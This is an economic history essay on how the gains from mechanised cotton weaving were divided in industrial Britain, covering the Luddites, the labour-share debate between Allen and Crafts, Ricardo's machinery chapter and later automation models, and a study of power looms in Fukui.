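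Poverty made it harder to leave the trade. Some villages switched from cotton to linen, but Chapman notes that other weavers could not spare the few days needed to learn the work, or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom, which was more than two weeks' pay in 1820. Others owed money to masters who had paid them in advance. In 1827, the Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* described the move from hand to power weaving as "gradual but certain". The committee proposed helping some weavers emigrate, specifically those who also worked small farms and might manage in a colony.

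The power loom's limits also kept some work in the cottages. Cunningham writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that in 1840 people still doubted whether a machine could ever weave certain fabrics.

### The Luddites and the loom-breakers of 1826

Some handloom weavers were Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. People often confuse the two groups, but the Luddite movement began in another trade, and each region had its own complaint. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) separates the Luddites into three main groups.

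The first attacks came from the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked knitting frames. They accepted the frame itself, which was how they made their living, but objected to wide frames, which employers used to make broad sheets of fabric that were cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. Knitting Together, a website on the history of the industry, dates wide frames to 1776 and explains that knitters earned less for these "cut-ups" because the work was quicker and needed less skill. The knitters also objected to employers who hired workers without the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

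A Nottingham magistrate explained how this turned into frame-breaking in a letter of February 1812, now in The National Archives' collection. In many places a fifth of the knitters had no work, so some hosiers (the merchants who gave out the knitting) offered it at reduced rates, and those who paid the full rate were undersold in London. The knitters targeted the underpaying hosiers' frames as well as the wide frames. They seldom touched other property, and when one of them took some cloth from a house, they returned it the next day. But a reward poster from the previous month concerns five broken frames that, according to the people who worked them, were earning the full price.

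In the West Riding of Yorkshire, most Luddites were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. Their case is much closer to the modern idea of automation, because the gig mill raised the surface by machine and the shearing frame trimmed it with less skilled labour, though not as well. In March 1812, a servant at Linthwaite said that thirty or more men with blackened or disguised faces entered his master's house at night, broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow the place up if they came back and found machinery there.

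Cotton weavers took part in the Luddite attacks in Lancashire and Cheshire, where they objected to steam looms driving down their pay. These looms were in large factories, so attacking them took a crowd, and the attacks often coincided with food riots. Binfield also found evidence that Luddites there acted to defend the spinning trade.

In March 1812 someone signing as "An Old Weaver" published a handbill in Manchester to persuade them to stop. He argued that cheap thread increases demand for weaving, and that cheap weaving creates more work for spinners. The golden age had shown that he was right about thread, but more work for spinners did not help weavers who were losing their own jobs to the machine.

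Binfield argues that high food prices and the loss of export markets hurt the Luddites more than machines did, and that machines were the easiest target. He points out that the attacks ended when the government withdrew the Orders in Council, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions. This is reasonable evidence, but the government had also sent in spies and thousands of troops, and it executed 17 men in 1813. The attacks could have ended because men were afraid, even if they resented the machines as much as ever, as the croppers in particular had good reason to do.

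The cotton weavers' largest attack on power looms came in April 1826, after the Luddite movement had ended. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* describes four days in which crowds in east Lancashire set out to destroy every power loom in the district and leave other property alone. Weavers there were earning between 5 and 8 shillings a week, food prices had risen sharply, and at least half of the weavers were short of work or had none. The article interprets the attack as a plea to a government that had ignored their strikes and petitions, rather than as hostility to machines. It could easily have been both, given that the number of power-loom weavers in British factories had more than tripled since 1823.

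## Who received the gains from mechanised cotton

Most of the gains from cotton machinery went to people who bought the cloth, many of them outside Britain. Inventors and mill owners kept some of the gains, but the weavers' losses do not show that mill owners gained what the weavers lost. Economic historians still disagree about whether owners of capital gained at workers' expense across the whole economy.

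### Inventors and mill owners

Harley writes that Arkwright and his partners made large profits for more than a decade while his patents protected them. Jedediah Strutt, who was already wealthy when he financed Arkwright, also did very well. Acemoglu and Johnson write that the big profits went to people who could win a large market share and defend their intellectual property. That description fits Arkwright much better than Crompton, who died poor.

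Most of the gains from Crompton's mule went to people who bought yarn. The mule was especially good at spinning fine yarn. According to Harley, a pound of 100-count yarn cost 761 pence in 1785–89 and 112 pence ten years later, adjusted for the cost of living (the count is the number of standard lengths in a pound, so higher counts are finer). Many spinners had mules by then, and competition between them brought the price down.

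Arkwright began to lose his advantage before his patents ended, because rivals were already copying his machines. In 1787 cotton manufacturers asked the government for help against Indian cloth, some of which sold for 20 per cent less than the lowest price they could accept without a loss. The manufacturers had a reason to exaggerate, but they would have had little need for help if they had still been making profits like Arkwright's.

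To find out what owners earned after that, Harley calculated profit rates from the account books of three cotton firms. The books understate profits because partners usually credited themselves with 5 or 6 per cent interest on their investment before calculating profit. Harley added this interest back. He then subtracted a salary for partners who ran the business and, where a firm had much machinery, an allowance for wear, and divided the result by the capital invested.

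Cardwell and Birley, the putting-out weaving firm, made an average of 11.4 per cent a year between 1777 and 1809. Samuel Greg's water-powered spinning mill at Quarry Bank made between 9.9 and 12.9 per cent from 1797 to 1815, depending on how fast the machinery is assumed to have worn out. William Gray and Sons, mule spinners in Bolton, recorded an average loss of £261 a year from 1801 to 1810. Their books probably leave out some interest paid to the family, so the true return may have been slightly positive. Profits also varied widely. Before salaries, Cardwell and Birley lost 10 per cent in 1793 and made 45 per cent in 1795, though wartime inflation exaggerated the good years by raising the value of unsold stock.

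Lenders to these firms received about 5 per cent, so the partners in the two healthier firms earned roughly twice as much as a lender. Harley considers this a normal reward for the risk in a trade where many firms failed. The average owner probably earned less, since even the Grays survived and later prospered, while many others failed. Greg's bank balance also suggests that profits were not exceptional. By September 1810 his firm had £69,047 in the bank, about two-thirds of its total assets. He would have had a strong reason to spend that money on more spindles if he had expected exceptional profits from them.

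But three firms are a small sample, and the spinning accounts begin only in 1796, eleven years after Arkwright lost his second patent, so they cannot show how quickly exceptional profits disappeared. The case for the 1780s therefore depends on the fall in yarn prices. Acemoglu and Johnson write that many employers did well, although they accept that nobody has a complete series of profits. Slow technical progress doesn't explain the ordinary returns. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a conference paper that uses the records of fourteen firms, finds that mule spinners' output per worker rose fastest between 1790 and 1815, the period that most of Harley's evidence covers.

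Ordinary returns could still make people rich. Cardwell and Birley's capital grew from about £12,000 in 1768 to nearly £140,000 in 1798, almost entirely because the partners left their earnings in the business. Harley's evidence counts against the idea that owning cotton machines paid more than the same money could have earned elsewhere at a similar risk.

### Buyers in Britain and abroad

Harley follows the price of one standard cotton cloth, a calico for printing, over more than forty years. The table divides the price into the cost of the raw cotton and the amounts added by spinning and weaving, in shillings adjusted for the cost of living.

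| | 1782–85 | 1796–1800 | 1811–15 | 1826–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 11.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Spinning | 31.5 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Weaving | 6.1 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Price of the cloth | 49.0 | 30.9 | 19.5 | 9.8 |

The real price fell by 80 per cent, or 39.2 shillings, and cheaper spinning accounted for 29 shillings of that. By the late 1820s, the 2.5 shillings added by spinning had to cover the mill's wages, fuel, machinery and profit. Even if the owner had kept all of it, he would have had less than a tenth of what cheaper spinning saved the buyer. Owners as a group could still make a lot of money because they sold much more. Britain's raw cotton imports rose from 26 million lb a year in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s.

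Another 8.6 shillings came from cheaper raw cotton, which had little to do with machines in Lancashire. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, helped by Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removed the seeds. Enslaved people grew much of this cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who praise the planters' response to demand without mentioning the growing intensity of slavery or the forced movement of enslaved people across the Deep South. Some of the buyers' gain therefore came at the expense of enslaved people, who are not counted in the British wage figures.

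A large share of the buyers were foreign. Cotton goods made up 6 per cent of British exports by value in 1784–86 and 42 per cent in 1814–16. As exports became cheaper, Britain's terms of trade worsened, so a given quantity of exports bought fewer imports. An index of the terms of trade fell 44 per cent, from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. Other exports and wartime conditions also affected the index, but cotton was by far the most important export that was rapidly getting cheaper.

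A country can still gain when this happens if its output grows faster than its export prices fall. Suppose a worker who used to make 10 pieces of cloth now makes 20, and each piece buys 44 per cent less sugar than before. The 20 pieces buy as much sugar as 11.2 used to, which is only 12 per cent more than the worker's output bought before. Foreign customers have received most of the benefit.

British workers also benefited from cheaper cotton clothes, but food and rent took up most of a working family's budget, and cotton machinery did not make those cheaper. Cotton factory workers' real wages fell by about 10 per cent between 1806 and 1820, and the average real wage for factory workers and handloom weavers together fell by about half.

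### Engels' pause

Cotton produced about 1 per cent of Britain's national income in the early 1780s and 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13, so the argument about who gained from industrialisation as a whole relies on national figures, which also cover farming, housing and every other trade. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) uses such figures to argue that owners of capital took most of the gains in the first half of the nineteenth century. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor.

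In Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. He calculated labour's share by multiplying the real wage by the number of workers and dividing by the country's real output. This share fell from an average of 55.8 per cent in the 1790s to 44.4 per cent in the 1850s, while capital's share rose from 25.9 to 47.1 per cent.

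Allen attributes this to capital being scarce while the number of workers kept growing, rather than to employers' power over their workers. In his model, the new inventions increased demand for machines, buildings and housing, and capital and labour could not easily replace each other, so the owners of capital earned more. Workers on average saved nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, and by the middle of the century they had invested enough for wages to start growing in line with output. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared.

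In *The Technology Trap*, a 2019 history of automation, Frey describes a similar pattern of stagnant wages, surging profits and a falling labour share in the Industrial Revolution. He presents it as a warning and thinks the present age of automation broadly resembles that period.

### Why Crafts gets a different answer

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share did not fall after 1800, and even rose to 60.2 per cent by 1860. He starts from the definition of the share:

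labour share = wL ÷ pY = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

Here *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of what the country produces and *Y* the quantity it produces. The share is therefore the wage, adjusted for the price of output, divided by output per worker. Allen had adjusted wages for the cost of living instead, because the price index that Crafts uses did not yet exist. The two indices differ because workers buy a different mix of goods from the mix they make.

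In a hypothetical country that makes only cloth and sells it abroad to pay for bread, workers receive £60 of every £100 earned. A new machine then doubles the amount of cloth, and the price of cloth halves. The country still earns £100 and the workers still receive £60, or 60 per cent. Bread costs the same as before, so their wages buy no more of it, even though each worker makes twice as much cloth. Dividing the wage measured in bread by the output measured in cloth would wrongly suggest that labour's share had halved to 30 per cent. Neither the workers nor their employers have more money, and the gain has gone to the foreigners who buy the cloth.

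Crafts's figures for 1840 show the same effect on a smaller scale. He starts from Allen's estimate that labour's share was 55.8 per cent in 1800. Between 1800 and 1840, wages adjusted for output prices rose by 34.2 per cent and output per worker by 26.4 per cent, which puts labour's share in 1840 at 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.264, or 59.2 per cent. Adjusted for the cost of living, wages rose by only 16.3 per cent, and the same formula gives 51.3 per cent. Allen's figure is 49.0 per cent, so the choice of price index explains most of their disagreement up to 1840.

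Adjusting wages for the cost of living explains less than half of the disagreement by 1860. For that year, Crafts's published indices and formula give a labour share of 62.1 per cent, slightly more than the 60.2 he prints. The adjustment lowers this to 54.8, still about 10 points above Allen's figure. Most of the remaining gap comes from output, since slower growth would have left less for owners to take. Allen's growth rates imply that output per worker rose by about 69 per cent between 1800 and 1860, but it rose by 44 per cent in the newer estimates that Crafts uses, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015.

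Allen expected the objection about prices, and he also calculated labour's share directly from money incomes, which requires no price index. He found a fall from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. This is good evidence that prices do not explain the whole fall. But the fall is fairly small, and it depends on earlier researchers' estimate of property income in 1801, which they based on tax returns. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks tax evasion was worse than they allowed for. If he is right, labour's share in 1801 was below 50 per cent, and some or all of the fall disappears. Allen answers that Clark relied on rents for new lettings, which in a time of inflation were higher than the rents most tenants paid.

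The table compares four estimates of labour's percentage share of national income. Allen's later figures come from social tables, which list the number of families in each class and their incomes.

| | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 55.8 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Crafts, 2020 | 55.8 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Clark, 2010 | 57.7 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Allen, 2019 | 56.6 (1798) | no figure | 56.6 (1846) | 55.1 (1867) |

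The steep fall appears only in Allen's 2009 series, and his later figures barely change over nearly seventy years. A roughly constant share after 1800 seems most likely. The evidence for an increase is weaker, because Crafts's series is erratic towards the end (65.3 per cent in 1850 and 60.2 per cent in 1860).

### The dispute over wages

These calculations depend on which wage series is used. Between 1780 and 1840, average real earnings rose by 12 per cent according to the historian Charles Feinstein, 18 per cent in Allen's revision of Feinstein's series, 35 per cent according to Humphries and Weisdorf, and 46.5 per cent according to Clark. Output per worker rose by about 38 per cent in the newer estimates, which is less than the rise in earnings on Clark's figures.

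The series differ partly because they count different things. Most estimates of yearly income start from a daily wage, but nobody knows how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) avoided this problem by using payments to workers hired by the year, and concluded that the older method underestimates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage series or Clark's, but notes that either would make labour's share even higher.

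Recent work has not settled the matter. Acemoglu and Johnson discuss a 2023 estimate by Morgan Kelly and colleagues, based on farm wages and adjusted for changes in each county's population. It puts the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833 at only 8 to 13 per cent, depending on the price index, compared with 21 per cent using Feinstein's wages. Kushnarev's master's dissertation, *Labour Market Concentration Since the British Industrial Revolution* (2026), offers the optimists some support. It finds that labour's share has risen over the long run since 1750, though it fell between about 1845 and 1865. But the dissertation uses Humphries and Weisdorf's wages, so this support is hardly independent.

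Even in Crafts's figures, earnings adjusted for the cost of living rose by only 14.3 per cent in the sixty years from 1770 to 1830. By 1840 they had risen by 27.1 per cent since 1770, and output per worker by 43.9 per cent. Output per worker had therefore grown 1.6 times as much as earnings, compared with nearly four times as much in the figures Frey used.

Rapid population growth explains much of the slow growth in real wages. Crafts estimates that population growth as fast as that of 1770–1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent in earlier centuries. Crafts and Mills, who modelled the English economy from 1570 to 1850, also attribute most of the slow wage growth to population growth. Wages can therefore stagnate without employers taking a larger share.

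People on both sides of the argument about AI have claimed more than this history supports. Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, cites the stable labour share to reject the claim that ordinary workers waited half a century for the benefits. But output grew slowly, so workers still waited a long time even with a stable share, as the 14.3 per cent in sixty years shows. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, cites Allen in blaming stagnant wages on workers' lack of bargaining power. Workers certainly had little, but Allen's *Engels' pause* attributes the stagnation to scarce capital and a growing population.

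### Profits and land rents

Crafts estimates that profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860. Land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent, while labour's share was about the same in 1860 as in 1770. Crafts concludes that income moved from the old rich to the new rich rather than from the poor to the rich.

Crafts's growth rates imply that total output rose about four and a half times over these ninety years, so landowners' total rents still rose by roughly three-quarters. Profits rose about eightfold, because industry and trade grew much faster than farming.

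His conclusion also fits the later decades better than the earlier ones. Between 1770 and 1800, the share of national income going to profits rose by 8.7 percentage points, while labour's share fell by 5.2 and land's by 3.5. Between 1800 and 1860, land's share fell by another 9.8 points, which labour and capital split almost equally. If owners gained at workers' expense, they did so mostly before 1800, when few factories used steam. These figures are uncertain because Crafts calculates profits as what remains after wages and rents, so any error in those carries over into profits.

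National profits are a poor guide to what mill owners made, because they also include the rent on houses, the earnings of small businesses and, from about 1840, the income of railways. The national profit rate in 1800 was 15.3 per cent before depreciation, or about 13 per cent after it at the rate Allen uses. The cotton firms Greg and Cardwell & Birley were earning around 10 to 13 per cent. The comparison is rough because the firms counted stock and trade credit as part of their capital, but cotton does not look unusually profitable. Capitalists in general, though, were earning a good deal more than in 1770, when the national rate was 9.8 per cent.

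### Why national figures hide the weavers

Handloom weavers made up about 3.5 per cent of the British workforce in 1801. If they had earned the average wage, halving their pay would have lowered labour's share of national income by about one percentage point. If they had earned twice the average, the share would have fallen by only about two points. In Crafts's series, labour's share rose by three points between 1800 and 1820, while the weavers' pay collapsed. It fell between 1770 and 1800, although weavers were doing better than ever for much of that time.

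The largest gains from mechanised cotton went to people who wore it, most of whom had never owned any of the machines. Competition kept most mill owners' returns close to normal, so the ruin of a trade is not evidence that the owners of the new machines are making exceptional profits. A particular group of workers may lose its livelihood even when labour's share of income is stable.

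## What decides how a machine's gains are divided

The gains from machines have sometimes been divided differently than they were in cotton. Some machines have raised wages, and others have kept their owners rich for decades. Economists have argued about the reasons since David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821.

### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo originally thought that machinery benefited everyone. The first firm to use a machine would make large profits until competitors bought it too and the product's price fell to the new cost of production. Landlords, capitalists and workers would then all gain by paying less for the product. Workers who lost their jobs would find others, because the capital that had employed them still existed and its owner would want to use it. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy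 and Taxation*. In it he kept this view for landlords and capitalists but withdrew it for workers, and explained why.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000 who farms and also manufactures necessities. Of this capital, £7,000 is buildings and tools, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and other goods that supports his workers for a year. He pays them £13,000 in wages, which they spend on his goods. Over the year they produce £15,000 of new goods, so he can put aside £13,000 for the next year's wages and live on the remaining £2,000, a profit of 10 per cent.

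One year he sets half of the workers to building a machine. He pays everyone as usual, but the other half produce only £7,500 of goods. The machine is also worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. He takes his usual £2,000 to live on, which leaves only £5,500 for wages.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine in use | none | none | £7,500 |
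| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the old wage, £5,500 supports only 42 per cent of the workforce. With the machine's help, these workers produce £7,500 of goods, enough to cover their wages and leave the owner the same profit as before. Ricardo called the total output the gross produce, and the part left for capitalists and landlords the net produce. An owner cares about the net produce, but the number of people he can employ depends on the gross produce. Ricardo wrote that he had mistakenly assumed that whenever the net produce rose, the gross produce would rise too. He concluded that the workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

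He still did not want to discourage machines. He argued that they arrived gradually, and that cheaper goods would make it easier to save, with the new savings paying for people to be employed again. A country that rejected machinery would also drive its capital abroad, and that capital would no longer employ anyone at home.

### What historians dispute

Meacci (2008) argues in *The Machinery Question* that most readers have misunderstood the example. The jobs disappear because the capitalist pays for the machine out of the stock that supported his workers. If he had saved his £2,000 profit each year instead, he could have paid for the machine in less than four years without drawing on their wages. Meacci points out that the jobs would disappear even if the new machine were identical to the old ones, so he thinks the example is about how owners finance machines, not about technology that replaces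 people. He thinks it fits the early Soviet Union's industrialisation better than Britain's.

This is a fair reading of the arithmetic, but it does not cover another of Ricardo's cases. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a bigger harvest by feeding horses the food that now supports fifty of them. If he switches, total output rises but the fifty men lose their jobs. The economist Nassau Senior replied to Ricardo in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830). He accepted that machinery could lower wages, but only when workers build it instead of making goods for other workers, or when it consumes more of those goods than it produces. Ricardo's horses would meet neither condition, because they produce more food than they eat. But the extra food belongs to the farmer, and he does not have to use it to hire the fifty men.

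It is also unclear why the capitalist would adopt a machine that leaves his profit at £2,000. *Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016) looks for unstated assumptions that would make the example work. In one version, the machine is suited to only one quality of land. The capitalist expects extra profit from it, but once the machine is in use, the landlord can charge more for that land, and the extra profit becomes rent. The lost jobs could return if landlords spent this rent on handmade luxuries, but in the paper's numerical example, rents would have to rise from 1,100 units of corn to 9,350 to replace all the jobs.

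The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell accepted that labour-saving machines could lower wages but denied that they could lower a country's total output. Samuelson (1988) agreed that workers could be worse off, but showed in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* that output can fall too. If, as Ricardo assumed, the population shrinks whenever wages drop below subsistence, there are fewer people to produce goods.

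Nobody knows exactly what changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. Piero Sraffa, who edited his works, sets out the evidence in an introduction now online as Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. In 1817, a pamphlet by John Barton arguing that machinery could harm workers did not persuade Ricardo. When the economist J. R. McCulloch endorsed Barton's idea in January 1820, Ricardo wrote to him that machinery never reduced the demand for labour. That autumn, in his notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, Ricardo observed that an owner does not care whether his capital consists of machines or wages, but people who live on wages care a great deal. He apparently still held his old view in late November, but by March 1821 Malthus was telling a correspondent that Ricardo had changed it. McCulloch, whom Ricardo had by then converted to his old view, complained bitterly.

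Acemoglu and Johnson think the handloom weavers' distress probably influenced Ricardo. He sat on a parliamentary committee on the poor laws from 1819, and in August of that year the authorities violently broke up a huge reform meeting in Manchester in the Peterloo Massacre. But he was still defending machinery to McCulloch after Peterloo, and Britain had few power looms at the time. His arguments with other economists better explain when he changed his mind, though the news from Lancashire may have made him more willing to listen.

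### Labour's share of the tasks

Ricardo believed that a stock of food and other goods limited how many workers anyone could employ. Economists have mostly dropped that idea, but they still separate what a machine does for output from what it does for workers. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work that Acemoglu and Johnson draw on, treat production as a long list of tasks. Machines do some of the tasks and workers do the rest. In the simplest version, every task accounts for the same share of spending, so labour's share of income equals its share of the tasks:

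wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

Suppose workers do 60 per cent of the tasks and output per worker is £50,000 a year, so the wage is £30,000. Machines then take over a sixth of the workers' tasks, which lowers labour's share from 0.6 to 0.5. If output per worker stayed the same, the wage would drop to £25,000. To keep it at £30,000, output per worker must reach £60,000, a rise of 20 per cent, because 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2.

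Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are. Suppose for now that the economy's capital is fixed. If machines do the tasks for 30 per cent less than workers did, they save 30 per cent on a tenth of all spending, so output per worker rises by only 3 or 4 per cent and the wage falls to about £26,000. For the wage to hold steady, the machines would have to do the tasks for about a sixth of what workers cost. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker is therefore worse for wages than a very cheap one, because it takes over the same tasks but adds much less output.

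Over time, firms can build more machines. Acemoglu and Johnson note that wages and output per worker will then move together if two conditions hold: doubling both workers and machines doubles output, and capital gets no more expensive as firms demand more of it. Owners then earn only the ordinary return on their machines, and the saving goes to wages. In Allen's account of early industrial Britain, the second condition failed because capital was scarce. Even when both conditions hold, the result applies to workers on average, and a person whose skill has lost its value may never recover.

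Workers can also gain new tasks. If output per worker rises by 10 per cent in the example, to £55,000, and labour's share stays at 0.5, the wage is £27,500. If new work in designing and repairing the machines then brings labour's share back to 0.55, the wage rises to £30,250. Acemoglu and Johnson consider new tasks a more powerful source of wage growth than automation's effect on output, because these tasks raise labour's share as well as the demand for workers.

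Demand for workers can grow without new tasks if people buy more of what those workers already make. If a machine halves the labour needed to make a chair, the chair trade keeps the same number of jobs only if it sells twice as many chairs. Otherwise the displaced workers need other trades to expand. Those trades may grow because people who save money on chairs spend it on other things, or because the trades themselves use the cheaper product, as weavers used cheap yarn. The power loom did less for other trades. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that machines already did much of the spinning by then, and that families spent too little on clothes for cheaper cloth to free much money for other things.

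### What firms keep and what buyers get

The simple task model assumes that firms compete, so it leaves out the rent a firm can keep when it has no close rival. Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. If a machine cuts the cost of a chair by £2 and the price falls by £1.50, pass-through is 75 per cent.

With enough competition, buyers get nearly all of the cost saving from a machine once every firm has it. Even a monopolist usually passes on some of the saving, because a lower price brings in more customers. Suppose nobody will pay more than £10 for a chair, and each £1 off the price brings in the same number of extra buyers. A monopolist whose chairs cost £4 to make earns the most by charging £7. If the cost falls to £2, the best price is £6, so buyers get half of the saving.

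Patents hold off competitors only until they expire or a court cancels them, but network effects can protect a firm for longer. A telephone service becomes more useful as more people join it, so a rival with slightly better technology will struggle to attract customers whose friends all use the old service. To win its first customers, however, a network's owner may charge very little in the early years, so buyers can gain from it before the lack of an alternative lets the owner raise prices.

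A firm may also own something scarce that the machine needs, such as a river site, a distribution system or a large body of customer records. Economists call this a complementary asset. Its owner can take much of the gain even when anybody can buy the machine, so the asset may be worth more than the machine. In Freni and Salvadori's version of Ricardo's example, the landlords take much of the gain this way.

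In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus concluded that American producers kept only a tiny fraction of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and that most of it went to consumers. In a 2004 version of the study, he put the producers' share at about 2.2 per cent.

Nordhaus inferred this share from the relation between productivity and profits. If firms kept much of the value they created, profits should be higher when productivity has been growing fast. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this portion shrinks by about a fifth each year. On those figures, an innovator whose invention saves £100 a year would keep £7 in the first year, £5.60 in the second and less than £1 in the tenth. The innovator would keep £35 in total, while buyers would go on saving nearly £100 every year.

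People can easily read too much into the 2 per cent estimate. It is an average for most of the economy, and 2 per cent of a very large gain is still a large sum. It includes productivity gains from practice and better organisation, which lower the average because competitors may learn the same things at the same time. Because the method measures profits, it counts anything workers won in higher pay as value that producers passed on. The data stop in 2001, before the largest online platforms had grown, and network effects should make those platforms' profits last longer.

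It is still good evidence against assuming that whoever introduces a technology will keep most of its value. Nordhaus calls that assumption the alchemist fallacy, after the alchemist who hopes to get rich by turning lead into gold but forgets that this would make gold cheap. He blames the fallacy for the 1990s bubble in technology shares.

### Bargaining over pay

When a firm does keep a rent, its workers may be able to win part of it. How much they win depends partly on their outside option, the best they could get if they left. In a standard model of wage bargaining:

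wage = outside option + workers' share × (value the worker adds − outside option)

Suppose a worker adds £500 of value a week, could earn £400 elsewhere, and can win a quarter of the difference. The wage is £425. A machine then raises the value the worker adds to £700. If nothing else changes, the wage rises to £475 and the employer keeps the other £225. But if firms across the district install the same machine and need fewer people, the amount the worker could earn elsewhere may fall to £320. The wage would then be £415, which is £10 less than before the machine, even though the worker adds £200 more.

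Unions increase the workers' share because an employer finds it much harder to replace all its workers at once than to replace one. Unions can win the most from firms that face little competition. Where competition has pushed the price down to cost, there is no excess profit to share, and higher pay leads to higher prices or fewer jobs.

Low pay doesn't necessarily make employers rich. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that when workers have little bargaining power, new firms may enter the trade to take advantage of it until the extra profit is gone.

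Employers can also hold wages down when workers have few other places to work, which economists call monopsony power. A mill that employs most of a valley may have to raise everybody's pay to attract one more worker, so it can make more money by hiring fewer people and paying them less than the value they add. Employers can gain the same power by agreeing not to compete for workers. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, factory owners in early industrial Britain informally agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another local employer. The government used the law to stop workers from combining to raise their wages but did not enforce it against employers.

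### Britain after 1850

From about 1850, British workers shared much more fully in rising productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change to new tasks and workers' stronger bargaining position. Railways and heavy industry created kinds of work that had barely existed, and factories hired more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs. American methods of standardising parts made unskilled workers more productive. Over the same period, more men gained the vote and trade unions became able to negotiate wages and conditions.

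The timing suggests that new tasks, more than votes or unions, began the recovery. Acemoglu and Johnson report wide agreement that real wages across the economy were growing steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, soon after the first successful railways. Most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and Parliament did not give unions secure legal status until 1871. Cotton factory workers, who used some of the country's most advanced machines, saw little increase in real pay until about 1850, so the early improvement must have come mostly from other industries. Votes and unions may still have helped workers keep up with productivity later in the century.

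Allen's explanation, that owners had saved enough for capital to stop being scarce, fits the same dates. Labour's share of national income could have stayed roughly stable either because new tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones or because capital was plentiful. Britain went through all of these changes at once, so it is a poor test of any one of them.

### Power looms in Fukui

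Economists can test these ideas better where some factories adopted a machine and their neighbours did not, as happened in Fukui, a Japanese prefecture that produced plain silk for export. Fukui City had electricity from 1899, mainly for lighting, but from 1908 the supply grew and spread to the surrounding areas, and most factories replaced their handlooms with power looms. In *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics*, a University of Tokyo discussion paper, Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2025) used records of 1,317 silk-weaving factories from 1904 to 1914 to compare factories that switched with others in the same town or village that did not, before and after the change.

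Relative to their neighbours, factories that switched kept the same number of women weavers and raised their daily pay by 7 to 10 per cent. They also employed 40 to 50 per cent more men, mostly as mechanics, though a typical factory had started with only about three men. Each woman now minded two or more looms, supplying them with thread and knotting broken threads, rather than working a loom by hand. This took much the same dexterity as handloom weaving, so employers had good reason to keep experienced weavers. In Lancashire, by contrast, handloom weavers mostly worked at home when the power loom arrived, and factory owners hired other people.

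Jobs disappeared elsewhere in Fukui. The prefecture's silk-weaving workforce fell from 24,031 in 1905 to 11,934 in 1914. Workshops with fewer than ten workers accounted for more than four-fifths of the loss, and handloom factories with low pay and low productivity closed. A study of only the factories that bought power looms would have found no job losses, because the losses were among their competitors. The closures also raised the average wage by removing the worst-paid jobs, which helps explain why real pay across the factories rose by more than 20 per cent.

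Employers kept most of the gain from the women's higher output. A weaver with power looms made two to three times as much cloth as before, but factories cut the payment per piece roughly in half. At half the rate, a weaver who doubled her output would earn the same, and one who tripled it would earn 50 per cent more. The measured rise in earnings, 7 to 10 per cent, is near the bottom of that range.

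Kawaguchi and colleagues take this as evidence of monopsony power. Most of the women came from nearby farming families and worked for only a few years before they married. Owners wrote minimum periods of service into contracts and formed associations to stop one another from poaching workers, though these agreements did not always hold.

In the study, weavers' pay rose only 5 to 10 per cent as much as their productivity, but this comparison probably makes the division look more unequal than it was. In accounts from 1910, labour received 55.4 per cent of the value added in a business using 10 handlooms and 38.2 per cent in one using 20 power looms. If pay rose by 7 to 10 per cent while labour's share fell that far, value added per worker must have risen by about 55 to 60 per cent, much less than the output of cloth per weaver. The difference makes sense because a power-loom factory also had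 to pay supervisors and mechanics. On these figures, pay rose roughly a seventh as much as value added per worker. This estimate is rough because it combines one set of accounts with averages from hundreds of factories.

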